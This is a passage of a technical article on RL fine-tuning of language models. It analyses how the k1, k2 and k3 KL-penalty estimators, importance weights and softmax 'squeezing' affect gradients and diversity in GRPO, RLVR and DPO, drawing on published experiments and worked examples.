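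- **k2 in the loss.** By the chain rule, ∇k2 = δ ∇log π, which again averages to the reverse-KL gradient.
- **k3 in the loss.** Here ∇k3 = (1 − π_ref/π) ∇log π. The first part averages to zero and the second to −Σ_v π_ref(v) ∇log π(v), which is the gradient of the forward KL.
- **k3 in the reward.** The two terms must add up to the reverse-KL gradient, so this one is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient.

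| Estimate | Expected value | Expected gradient in the reward | Expected gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | reverse KL | ∇ reverse KL | 0 |
| k2 | E[δ²]/2 | E[(δ²/2) ∇log π] | ∇ reverse KL |
| k3 | reverse KL | ∇ reverse KL − ∇ forward KL | ∇ forward KL |

An accurate estimate of the KL can therefore have a useless gradient, while a biased estimate can have the right one. Tang and Munos show that the effect of k3 depends on an arbitrary coefficient by multiplying its correction term by a factor λ, which gives δ + λ(π_ref/π − 1). The expected value is the reverse KL for every λ, but when the estimate is used in the loss, its expected gradient is λ times the forward-KL gradient. At λ = 0, the estimate is k1 and its expected gradient is zero, so the regularisation disappears.

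When k3 is in the loss, training also has a different optimum, so the same β can restrain the policy by a very different amount. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. The policy that maximises reward minus β times the reverse KL gives the worse answer a probability of 0.005%. With the forward KL instead, the formula in Tang and Munos gives it 4.8%.

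### When the penalty pushes the wrong way

The expected gradients on the five logits show how each combination affects rare tokens. Using either k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss gives the reverse-KL gradient already calculated for this example. A negative entry again means the logit rises.

| Token | Log-ratio | k1 in reward or k2 in loss | k3 in loss | k2 in reward | k3 in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
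| 1 | 0.29 | 0.125 | 0.150 | −0.013 | −0.025 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.020 | 0.000 | −0.016 | −0.020 |
| 3 | −0.41 | −0.048 | −0.050 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 4 | −0.92 | −0.040 | −0.060 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| 5 | −1.61 | −0.017 | −0.040 | 0.012 | 0.023 |

In the last two columns, the penalty raises the probability of token 1, which the policy already favours too much, and lowers the probabilities of tokens 4 and 5, which it has nearly dropped. This happens because k2 and k3 are large whenever the policy's probability for a token is far above or far below the reference. When the program samples token 5, it subtracts a k3 penalty of 2.39 from the reward, and the update makes token 5 even rarer, so its k3 value is higher the next time it is sampled. By contrast, k1 is negative for token 5, so subtracting it increases the reward and makes the token more likely.

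k1 in the loss has no preferred direction, but each sample still moves the logits. When the program samples token 1, the gradient on its logit is 0.40, and when it samples another token the gradient is −0.60. With probabilities of 60% and 40%, these cancel on average. In any one batch they add noise, and the noise grows with β.

Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss gives the right expected gradient, because it restores both terms of the product rule. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another solution, in which the training library verl reports the value of k3 but passes the gradient of k2 to the optimiser.

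### How large a single update can be

Expected gradients hide large differences between individual samples. Both k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss multiply ∇log π by the log-ratio, whereas k3 in the loss multiplies it by 1 − π_ref/π:

| π/π_ref | Multiplier for k1 in reward or k2 in loss | Multiplier for k3 in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −1.00 |
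| 1/100 | −4.61 | −99.00 |

Liu and colleagues call k3 in the loss a first-order approximation to the reverse-KL gradient, because the two multipliers agree near a ratio of 1. Further from 1, the k3 multiplier never exceeds 1 for a token that the policy has made more likely than it was under the reference model, but has no limit for one that it has made less likely. The variance of the k3 multiplier equals the chi-squared divergence between the reference model and the policy, which is 0.31 in the five-token example, compared with 0.12 for the log-ratio. k3 therefore gives gradients that vary more than k1's, even though it varies less as an estimate of the KL.

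In expectation, k3 in the loss acts like the forward KL and pushes hard to raise the probability of a token that has fallen close to zero under the policy. But nearly all of that push comes from the few visits on which the program samples the token. If token 5's probability falls to one in 10,000, the multiplier is −499 on about one visit in 10,000, and on the other visits the penalty has almost no direct effect on the token's logit. If a run never samples the token, the penalty doesn't protect it.

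Liu and colleagues suggest a bounded alternative when stability matters most, a loss also used to train the MiniMax-01 language model. It multiplies ∇log π by π − π_ref, which always lies between −1 and 1, but it pulls only very weakly on rare tokens. For token 5 in the original example, the multiplier is −0.04, compared with −1.61 for the log-ratio and −4 for k3.

### Charging a token for what follows it

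The derivations above concern one prefix, but the exact gradient of the sequence-level KL also depends on what follows a token. In terms of samples, it multiplies the token's ∇log π by the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones:

∇ sequence-level KL = E[Σ_t (δ_t + δ_(t+1) + … + δ_T) ∇log π(y_t|x, y_<t)]

Earlier log-ratios drop out because the token can't affect them. The token-level gradient also drops the later ones, keeping only the current one, δ_t. It still pulls each next-token distribution towards the reference model, but it doesn't account for how a token affects divergence later in the response.

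This affects Liu and colleagues' claim that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are interchangeable, which they prove by treating a whole response as one action. Squaring the log-ratio of the whole response gives the sequence-level gradient, but squaring each token's log-ratio and adding the squares gives only the token-level part. k3 in the loss, as GRPO applies it, is also a token-level penalty. Tang and Munos point out that its expected gradient is not that of any established divergence between whole responses, because it sums the gradients of forward KLs at prefixes sampled from the policy, while a sequence-level forward KL would use prefixes from the reference model.

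Suppose the prompt is again "Name a fruit", β is 0.1, and the reference model gives "Apple" and "Pear" 50% each. "Apple" leads to an expected reward of 0.9 and no further divergence, while "Pear" leads to a reward of 1.0 but a later divergence of 2 nats. The penalty for that divergence is 0.2, which reduces the value of "Pear" to 0.8. If the probabilities of later tokens are held fixed, training with the sequence-level gradient settles at a probability of 27% for "Pear", compared with 73% for the token-level gradient, which leaves out the later penalty.

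The sequence-level gradient is the correct one for maximising reward minus the sequence-level KL. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) add that an update that is not the gradient of any objective may be unstable near an optimum.

The main argument for the token-level gradient is that it is less noisy. If the log-ratios were independent and each had a standard deviation of 0.35, their sum over 1,000 tokens would have a standard deviation of 11. Summing over the vocabulary also gives the exact token-level gradient at each visited prefix, whereas summing over every possible continuation is infeasible. The token-level gradient also has no term favouring responses that are easy to match, such as the refusals in the distillation run of Strauss and colleagues.

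Yao and colleagues tested the later log-ratios in GRPO. Their method, FRPO, first computes GRPO's usual score for a response and then subtracts, for each token, β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards. They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems and measured pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 responses is correct. Averaged over their six benchmarks, the results in per cent were:

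| Model | GRPO without penalty | GRPO with penalty in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

FRPO was clearly better only on the largest model and slightly worse on the middle one. FRPO also uses k1, whereas GRPO's loss normally uses k3, so the later log-ratios may not account for the whole difference.

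### What happened in training

The language-model experiments on these choices used mathematics, puzzles, code or distillation. None used a reward model trained on human preferences, so they are good tests of the gradients but weaker evidence about RLHF.

Tang and Munos first tested distributions over 100 options, few enough to compute the exact gradient for comparison. Without a reward, the KL from the reference distribution grew with k1 in the loss. It fell with k3 in the loss, but more slowly than with the reverse-KL gradient. With a reward, the reverse-KL gradient brought the policy closer to the optimal one as the number of samples per update increased. With k3 in the loss, the policy instead approached the optimum for the forward KL.

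They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by RLVR on mathematics problems, with β at 0.001. Putting k1 in the loss led to the most KL for a given reward, while k3 in the loss and the reverse-KL gradient did about equally well. Tang and Munos suggest that this is because the policy stayed close to the reference model, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. The five-token example supports this explanation. Its forward KL is 0.103, about 30% above the reverse KL, but if every probability had moved only a tenth as far, the gap would be 1%.

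The distillation experiment started with two models that were much further apart, a 70-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. Using k3 in the loss reduced the reverse KL only slightly. The token-level reverse-KL gradient reduced it steadily, and the sequence-level gradient reduced it faster. Dropping the earlier log-ratios or subtracting the average log-ratio of the other responses lowered the noise and helped further.

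Shah and colleagues found a larger difference in ordinary RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, with values of β from 0.05 to 1:

| Combination | Result in training |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | stable |
| k1 in the loss | unstable in several runs, including most of those with Llama |
| k3 in the reward | partial or complete collapse at every β |
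| k3 in the loss | stable |

They attribute the collapses to high bias and variance. A more specific possible explanation is that the gradient on rare tokens is reversed, but they did not test this.

Of the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward gave better final scores than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its relative advantage averaged 6% on two mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the advantage was larger on mathematics (16%) than on the science questions (4%). A further Qwen run with k3 in both the reward and the loss also beat k3 in the loss alone, which suggests that the gradient matters more than which estimate supplies it.

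Shah and colleagues saw a performance gap where Tang and Munos saw none, and a large divergence probably doesn't explain it. Shah and colleagues used a β at least 50 times as high, which would normally keep the policy closer to the reference model. But they compared runs at equal β, whereas Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal KL. k3 in the loss gave a lower forward KL from the reference model, and a larger β lowered the scores of both combinations, so k3 may have restrained the policy more. The two combinations also differed in whether the gradient was sequence-level or token-level. Shah and colleagues say that their measurements don't explain the difference in performance.

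Liu and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 7,300 mathematics prompts and β at 0.5. Training with k1 in the loss looked almost the same as training with no penalty, so the added noise did no visible harm here. With k2 in the loss, the policy stayed closer to the reference model than with k3, and rewards and response lengths varied less.

The two papers report opposite results on diversity. Liu and colleagues measured slightly higher entropy with k2 in the loss than with k3, while Shah and colleagues measured lower entropy with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. Both k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward target the reverse KL, so these runs do not show which direction of KL keeps more alternatives available.

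Normalisation can also make a sound combination harmful. Yao and colleagues report that all three of their models collapsed when they subtracted the penalty from the reward before GRPO's group normalisation. Shah and colleagues had stable runs with k1 in the reward, but their method only subtracts the average reward of the other responses, while GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. If every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only through the penalty, so dividing by their standard deviation cancels β and makes the penalty a full-sized training signal, however small β is.

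Yao and colleagues give a more general reason. With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate p, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximise 2 arcsin √p on each prompt instead of p. Because this function is nonlinear, subtracting a penalty before normalisation generally gives a different result from subtracting it afterwards, which is why FRPO adds its log-ratios after normalisation.

### Samples from an older policy

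All the expected gradients above assume that the samples come from the current policy. Training programs often split a large batch of samples into several updates, so after the first update the samples come from an older policy. Asynchronous systems, which save time by generating samples during training, use even older ones.

The standard correction is an importance weight. If a token had probability π_old when the program sampled it and has probability π now, the program multiplies the token's contribution by

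w = π/π_old

Weighting each of the old policy's samples by π/π_old gives the same expected average as sampling from the current policy, because π_old × (π/π_old) = π. A token counts half if its probability has fallen from 0.02 to 0.01, and double if it has risen from 0.01 to 0.02.

Without the weight, the expected gradient of k1 in the loss is no longer zero. It becomes E_old[∇log π] = −∇KL(π_old, π), so minimising k1 drives the policy away from the older one. This may partly explain why Shah and colleagues saw worse instability from k1 in the loss when they split batches into several updates. k1 in the reward remained stable in a run with batches of 1,024 and updates of 256.

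A penalty in the reward usually receives the correction automatically, because PPO and GRPO already multiply the score by w and limit how far w can push an update. A separate penalty in the loss does not receive it automatically, and Liu and colleagues say that implementations have always omitted the weight from that penalty. They recommend turning the penalty into a fixed multiplier of ∇log π and giving it the same weight and limits as the reward.

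For k3, the result depends on whether the program differentiates the weight. If it treats w as a fixed number, the corrected gradient is still that of the forward KL. If it differentiates the product w × k3, it gets

∇(w k3) = w (k3 ∇log π + ∇k3)

The bracket contains both terms of the product rule, so its average is the reverse-KL gradient at that prefix. Shah and colleagues note that this also works for k1. Differentiating the weight w supplies the missing term even when the samples are fresh and w equals 1.

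These token-level corrections don't adjust for how often the older policy reached each prefix, and they omit a token's effect on later divergence. An exact sequence-level correction would multiply the weights of all tokens in a response, which quickly becomes impractical. If each of 1,000 tokens has a weight of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and a few responses can dominate a batch. Shah and colleagues therefore treat the old-sample case as an empirical question.

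They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, at three levels of asynchrony and with β at only 0.005. Training became unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss, or with k3 in the reward. It was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH, and k1 in the reward again gave the better scores.

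An importance weight can only rescale tokens that the older policy sampled. If a token's probability has risen from one in a million to one in a hundred since the program generated the batch, its correct weight is 10,000, but the batch almost certainly doesn't contain it. Until the program generates new responses, the penalty can affect that token only through updates to the tokens in the batch.

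## How an update on one sampled token moves the others

Every update to a sampled token's probability also changes the probabilities of tokens outside the batch, through the softmax and the network's shared parameters.

### From logits to probabilities

The simplest case is a single prefix at which every logit is a free parameter. PPO, GRPO and similar methods multiply ∇log π of the sampled token by a number A, called the advantage. A is positive if the response scored better than expected and negative if it scored worse. One step with learning rate η then changes the logits by

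Δz = ηA(e_u − p)

where u is the sampled token, e_u is a vector with one at u and zero elsewhere, and p is the vector of probabilities. A positive update raises the sampled token's logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. A negative update does the reverse.

A higher logit does not guarantee a higher probability. For a small step, the change in log p_c is the change in token c's own logit minus the average change of all logits, weighted by their probabilities. That average is ηA(p_u − S), where S is the sum of the squared probabilities. Multiplying by p_c gives the change in probability:

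Δp_c = ηA p_c (1[c = u] − p_c − p_u + S)

Zhang, Liao and colleagues derive the same formula for on-policy distillation in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026). They point out that S − p_u is a threshold. A negative update raises an unsampled token's probability if it is above the threshold and lowers it if it is below. A positive update does the opposite.

### The squeezing effect

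Take the policy from the five-token example, for which S is 0.434, and suppose the program samples the third token and gives it an advantage of −1. The threshold is then 0.334. The changes below are per unit of η:

| Token | Probability | Change in logit | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | +0.60 | +0.159 | +0.27 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.021 | −0.08 |
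| 3 | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.123 | −1.23 |
| 4 | 0.04 | +0.04 | −0.012 | −0.29 |
| 5 | 0.01 | +0.01 | −0.003 | −0.32 |

The logits of all four alternatives rise, but only token 1 becomes more probable. The logits of tokens 2, 4 and 5 rise by less than the average of 0.334, so these tokens lose probability along with the token the update was meant to suppress.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They analyse logistic regression with fixed input features, where the logits follow the same update. They prove that a negative step of any size lowers the targeted token's probability and raises that of the most probable other token. The remaining tokens may gain or lose probability, but they tend to lose more when the distribution is more peaked and when the targeted token is less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect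 in a plain softmax classifier, so the effect does not depend on deep networks or on language.

The last column of the table matters most for rare tokens. As p_c approaches zero, the change in log-probability approaches ηA(S − p_u), which does not depend on p_c, so a rare token loses the same fraction of its probability however rare it already is. But the KL penalty's pull on a rare token's logit shrinks as the token's probability falls. With the reference model from the five-token example and β at 0.05, the exact penalty gradient raises the log-probability of token 5 by about 0.004 per visit, per unit of η. One negative update on token 3 lowers token 5's log-probability by 0.32, and undoing that would take about 80 such visits.

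Updates on other tokens can also undo the loss. Here are the changes in probability and entropy when the program gives an advantage of −1 to each token in turn:

| Token with negative update | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.141 | +0.104 | +0.027 | +0.008 | +0.002 | +0.17 |
| 2 | +0.249 | −0.234 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.002 | −0.24 |
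| 3 | +0.159 | −0.021 | −0.123 | −0.012 | −0.003 | −0.28 |
| 4 | +0.123 | −0.036 | −0.029 | −0.054 | −0.004 | −0.25 |
| 5 | +0.105 | −0.044 | −0.032 | −0.015 | −0.014 | −0.20 |

For any distribution, a negative update on the most probable token raises the probabilities of all the others, because S never exceeds the highest probability and so the threshold cannot be positive. In the bottom row, token 5 loses less probability than tokens 2, 3 and 4, even though the update targeted token 5.

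The entropy column follows a formula from *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026). As a rule of thumb, a negative update lowers the entropy if the sampled token was more surprising than average, that is, if −log p_u is greater than the entropy. *STARE* (2026) and *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) also find that the effect on entropy depends on the advantage and the sampled token's probability.

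If every token receives the same advantage, the rows cancel on average, because the policy samples token 1 on 60% of visits and the flattening on those visits offsets the sharpening on the other 40%. Squeezing persists on average only if the less likely tokens receive worse advantages than the top token. The reward then justifies some concentration, but the probability lost by other tokens, which may be as good as the top one, is drift.

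A negative update doesn't equalise the probabilities of the unsampled tokens, even when it raises the entropy of the whole distribution. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) prove that a stronger negative update never raises the entropy among the unsampled tokens. In the top row of the table, token 2's probability grows by 42% per unit of η, while token 5's grows by only 18%.

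### Positive updates and the KL penalty's own samples

For small steps, a positive update reverses every sign in the table. Rewarding token 1 lowers the probabilities of all the others. Rewarding token 3 takes probability from token 1 and gives some of it to tokens 2, 4 and 5, even if those three lead to bad responses, so positive updates can cause drift as well as negative ones.

The KL penalty uses the same kind of update. With k1 in the reward, each sampled token receives an additional advantage of

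A = −β log(p_u/q_u)

where q_u is the reference model's probability. With k3 in the loss, the additional advantage is β(q_u/p_u − 1). In either case the rest of the update is e_u − p, so samples from the penalty can squeeze rare tokens too.

Suppose the reference model gives the five tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, so the policy uses token 2 too often and tokens 3 to 5 too rarely. On a quarter of visits, the program samples token 2, computes a log-ratio of 0.22 and makes a negative update. This lowers token 2's probability as intended, but it also raises token 1, which was already at its reference probability, and pushes tokens 3 to 5 even further below theirs. Tokens 3 to 5 recover over many visits, because the program makes a positive update whenever it samples one of them, but over few visits the penalty can add to the drift it is supposed to correct.

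Zhang and colleagues also bound how far the sampled token's own probability can move. To first order, the change lies between η|A|p_u(1 − p_u)² and twice that amount. It is therefore small for very rare and very common tokens, even if the log-ratio is large. Their distillation runs showed this pattern, with the largest changes for tokens of intermediate probability.

In GRPO, if every response to a prompt fails, all rewards equal the group average, so the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty updates the model. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *ExPO* that the KL term then dominates and the model regresses. According to *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026), when some responses succeed, the penalty acts as a floor near the reference value, while positive updates raise probabilities until GRPO's limit on each update stops them.

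### Shared parameters

A language model computes its logits rather than learning each one as a free parameter. The network turns the prefix into a hidden state h, which is a list of numbers. The logit of token v is z_v = w_v · h, where w_v is that token's output vector. An update can change the logits of unsampled tokens by changing h or the output vectors.

Consider h first. The gradient of log p_u with respect to h is w_u − w̄, where w̄ is the average output vector, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If training moves h by ηA times this gradient, then for a small step

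Δlog p_c = ηA (w_c − w̄) · (w_u − w̄)

An unsampled token's probability moves in the same direction as the sampled token's if their output vectors differ from the average in similar ways, and in the opposite direction if they differ from it in opposite ways. The earlier formula is the special case in which every token's vector points in its own direction.

For example, the tokens "apple", "banana" and "apples" might have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.9, 0.1). A positive update on "apple" raises its log-probability by 0.13 per unit of η and lowers that of "banana" by 0.38. It also raises that of the unsampled token "apples" by 0.08, whereas with free logits it would have fallen by 0.20. A negative update would lower "apples" along with "apple", so a token can also lose probability because it resembles one that appeared in a bad response.

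The output vectors carry the update to other prefixes. The same step moves each w_v by ηA(1[v = u] − p_v)h. At another prefix with hidden state h′, the logit of v therefore changes by

ηA(1[v = u] − p_v)(h · h′)

An update at a visited prefix also changes the logits at an unvisited one, in the same pattern but scaled by how well the two hidden states align. The pattern depends on the probabilities at the visited prefix, which may be quite different from those at the unvisited one, and no sample at the unvisited prefix corrects the result.

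Ren and Sutherland give a version for the whole network. It multiplies the push e_u − p at the trained prefix by a matrix comparing how the parameters affect the logits at the two prefixes, then converts the logit changes into changes in log-probability. Training an image classifier on a handwritten 4 made it more likely to read a similar-looking 9 as a 4, but hardly changed its predictions for dissimilar digits.

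Ren and Sutherland looked for the same spread in language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples from a preference dataset and tracked the probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. During supervised fine-tuning, the preferred answer to one question also became more probable as a reply to a different question, although that combination never occurred in training. They suggest that this could explain some hallucinations. Random sequences of words, which have little in common with the training answers, became less probable throughout.

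Zhou and colleagues expect little interaction between different responses, because gradients with billions of dimensions rarely align unless the questions and the reasoning are very similar. They add a lemma for a simplified model in which the responses' logits have orthogonal gradients of equal size. But in that model the interaction between two responses is proportional to S minus both their probabilities, as it is for two tokens here. It does not generally vanish when one response is rare, and many weak interactions can add up.

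Zhang and colleagues measured the total effect in distillation. When they updated the student on a single position, the sampled token's probability moved in the direction of its advantage almost 100% of the time. This agreement fell as they included more positions, reaching about 50%, or chance level, in ordinary training. Adding up the first-order effects of all positions gives a formula for the actual movement, which they compared with the changes measured after one gradient step.

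A few positions can dominate this total. Among 200 positions from one batch, one end-of-text token had an advantage of −22.5 and accounted for 32% of the influence that positions had on one another. The student gave this token far more probability than the teacher did. Continued training suppressed the student's usual endings and led it into long, repetitive text on which the teacher was unreliable. The two models still agreed closely at the prefixes the student visited, so a small divergence on sampled text did not indicate good behaviour.

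In preference training the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so log-ratios of this size should be rare at first. One pair in the same study is closer to that situation, with a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student and the same model after further reinforcement learning as the teacher. This student learned well at many kinds of prefix, including held-out ones. A less closely matched student moved further from the same teacher at held-out prefixes where the student was confident and the two models already disagreed strongly. The danger from shared parameters therefore probably grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

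### Squeezing in preference training

The clearest evidence of squeezing on preference data comes from Ren and Sutherland's experiments with DPO, which trains a model to make preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable. After some training, every kind of response they tracked became less probable, including rephrasings of both answers and even the preferred answers, a problem known as likelihood displacement.

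The probability had gone to the model's most probable token at every prefix of each preferred answer. Within eight epochs, the summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63, faster than that of the preferred answers during supervised fine-tuning, which rose from −130 to −90. DPO was therefore strengthening the model's existing predictions, which did not necessarily form a good answer.

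Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the probabilities of the other responses fall faster, which fits the analysis because longer fine-tuning makes the distribution more peaked. Squeezing may not explain the whole decline, though. The proof considers only the negative update, whereas DPO also makes a positive one, and the two interact through the shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland note that the two updates cancel if both responses have the same prefix.

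DPO is also prone to squeezing because it trains on a fixed dataset. The rejected answers often contain tokens to which the policy assigns low probability, and negative updates on such tokens squeeze the most. In online training, most negative updates are on likely tokens.

### Do negative updates preserve diversity?

Two papers on RLVR appear to disagree about how negative updates affect diversity. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, conclude that negative updates preserve it. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, argue that positive and negative updates both concentrate probability on the top token. *SPS* (2026) also attributes the sharpening of policies in reinforcement learning to squeezing.

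Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. One version learned only from correct responses and another only from incorrect ones. These are the percentages of test problems for which at least one of k responses was correct:

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
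| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training on incorrect responses alone produced most of the improvement on single attempts and did not lower the score at 256 attempts. Training on correct responses alone lowered the model's MATH score at 256 attempts by almost six points. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less reliable because the test has only 30 problems and the lead over the untrained model is two problems. Entropy on held-out problems stayed close to its original level with training on incorrect responses, fell quickly with training on correct ones, and ended in between with PPO and GRPO.

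Zhu and colleagues explain this result with the logit update. A negative update raises the logits of unsampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and they interpret this as a soft redistribution to other plausible tokens. The five-token example shows the weakness in this explanation. An update shares out the lost probability proportionally only if it raises all the other logits by the same amount. If it raises likely tokens' logits by more, those tokens gain at the expense of the unlikely ones.

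Peng and colleagues sorted the tokens at each prefix by probability and tracked the average log-probability of each rank while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Under GRPO, the log-probability of the sampled tokens moved towards that of the top-ranked token, and the gap between the top token and the lower ranks widened. Training only on correct responses strengthened this trend, while training only on incorrect responses slowed it but did not stop it. Their method, CaSP, builds on these findings by treating negative updates on the top-ranked token differently from the rest.

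When lower-ranked tokens lose probability, a user who samples repeatedly gets fewer different tokens. Peng and colleagues give the expected number of different next tokens in K samples as Σ_v [1 − (1 − p_v)^K]. For the five-token policy, 16 samples contain 3.4 different tokens on average. After one negative update of size η = 1 on token 3, the average falls to 2.8.

The two groups' measurements are compatible. Negative-only training can keep entropy near its starting level while the top token slowly gains probability relative to the others, and both groups found that negative updates concentrate probability much less than positive ones do. They disagree mainly about the mechanism, and neither explanation is complete.

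Peng and colleagues attribute the effect of positive updates to frequency, because the program samples the top token most often and therefore rewards it most often. Frequency alone cannot explain the trend, because each positive update on another token takes probability from the top one. If all tokens are equally good, the top token's gains and losses cancel on average, as they do for negative updates.

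The two objectives that Zhu and colleagues define are equivalent. One maximises the total probability of correct responses and the other minimises the total probability of incorrect ones, and these totals add up to one for every prompt. With enough fresh samples and the same scaling, both kinds of training would make the same update.

The difference must therefore come from how training uses finite batches. Zhu and colleagues split each batch into several updates, and the two versions learned from different numbers of responses. Problems that the model already solves are another likely cause. If all eight responses are correct, positive-only training still rewards whichever tokens happened to be sampled. A token with a probability of 0.01 at the first prefix is absent from 92% of such groups. These random gains and losses tend to eliminate rare tokens over time, because a token is sampled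 less often as it becomes rarer. Negative-only training makes no update on these problems, and neither does GRPO apart from the KL term. This is consistent with GRPO's intermediate entropy. Zhu and colleagues consider it a strength that negative updates stop once the model no longer makes mistakes.

More direct evidence of squeezing comes from runs that changed only some of the negative updates. Chen and colleagues let RLVR make larger negative updates on improbable tokens and smaller ones on probable tokens, and entropy fell steadily, as the formula predicts. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* reports that the opposite intervention, restricting negative updates on improbable tokens, raised entropy and drove training towards collapse. Some squeezing may therefore be useful, because it removes bad rare tokens as well as good ones.

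Whether a negative update removes good alternatives depends on the position in the response. Yeo and colleagues took incorrect answers to mathematics problems and had the model restart from different points in them. Qwen3-8B-Base succeeded in 3% of new attempts when it restarted where it had been confident, and in 16% when it restarted where it had been uncertain. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the rates were 7% and 16%. The experiment used only 20 problems per model, but it suggests that negative updates at uncertain positions can suppress alternatives that would have led to correct answers.

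Yeo and colleagues therefore weaken negative updates at uncertain positions and strengthen positive ones there. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 43% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 attempts before training, 33% after GRPO, and 53% after training with their method. Because the method changes both kinds of update, this result doesn't isolate the effect of weakening the negative ones.

These RLVR results may not carry over fully to RLHF, where a larger β would counteract some of the concentration. They also come from training that scored whole answers as right or wrong, whereas a reward model gives graded scores, which would distribute positive and negative advantages differently.

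### More samples per prompt

If unsampled tokens cause the trouble, sampling more responses should reduce it. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, analyse this for one prefix at which some next tokens are correct and the others incorrect. The program draws N tokens, gives the correct ones a reward R_c and the incorrect ones a reward R_w, and leaves the unsampled ones at zero. In a single small update, the total probability of correct tokens changes by

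(η/N) [(R_c − M) Q⁻ A₂ + (M − R_w) Q⁺ B₂ + M (Q⁺ U⁻ − Q⁻ U⁺)]

Q⁺ and Q⁻ are the total probabilities of all correct and all incorrect tokens. M is the sum of the sampled tokens' rewards, each weighted by the token's probability. A₂ and B₂ are the sums of squared probabilities over the sampled correct and sampled incorrect tokens, and U⁺ and U⁻ are the same sums over the unsampled correct and unsampled incorrect tokens.

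The A₂ and B₂ terms can't be negative, so raising the logits of sampled correct tokens and lowering those of sampled incorrect ones always helps. The remaining term can have either sign. If rewards in the batch are mostly positive, the update lowers the logits of all unsampled tokens, which does harm when probability is more concentrated within the correct ones than within the incorrect ones. If rewards are mostly negative, the update raises those logits, which does harm when probability is more concentrated within the incorrect ones.

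With N samples, a token with probability p adds p²(1 − p)^N to the unsampled sums on average. For p = 0.01, this falls from 0.000085 with 16 samples to 0.0000006 with 512. For p = 0.001, it only falls from 0.0000010 to 0.0000006, because 512 samples miss the token 60% of the time. Larger samples protect the total probability of correct tokens mainly by including more of the moderately rare ones, and do much less for any one very rare token.

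Liu and colleagues simulated a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, and varied the sample size N from 4 to 51,200. Small samples often lowered the probability of some correct tokens, even as the total probability of all correct tokens rose. These decreases disappeared with very large samples.

They then continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of RLVR with 16 responses per prompt. Its mathematics scores rose again with 512 responses per prompt but eventually declined with 16. This supports using larger samples but does not isolate the effect of unsampled tokens, because more responses also make the gradient less noisy and leave fewer prompts on which every response receives the same reward.

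The formula also assumes that all N samples come from the same prefix, which is true only at the start of a response. Even 512 responses soon diverge, and after that the probabilities of unsampled tokens change only through the softmax and the shared parameters.

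## Offline preference training and the responses it never sees

Unlike online training, which can draw more responses, DPO never samples from the policy. It also has no separate KL penalty to limit any rise in an unseen response's probability. The penalty is used only to derive the loss, and that derivation assumes that the policy fits the reward of every possible response.

### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

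The policy π* that maximises the penalised reward multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divides by the constant Z(x). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

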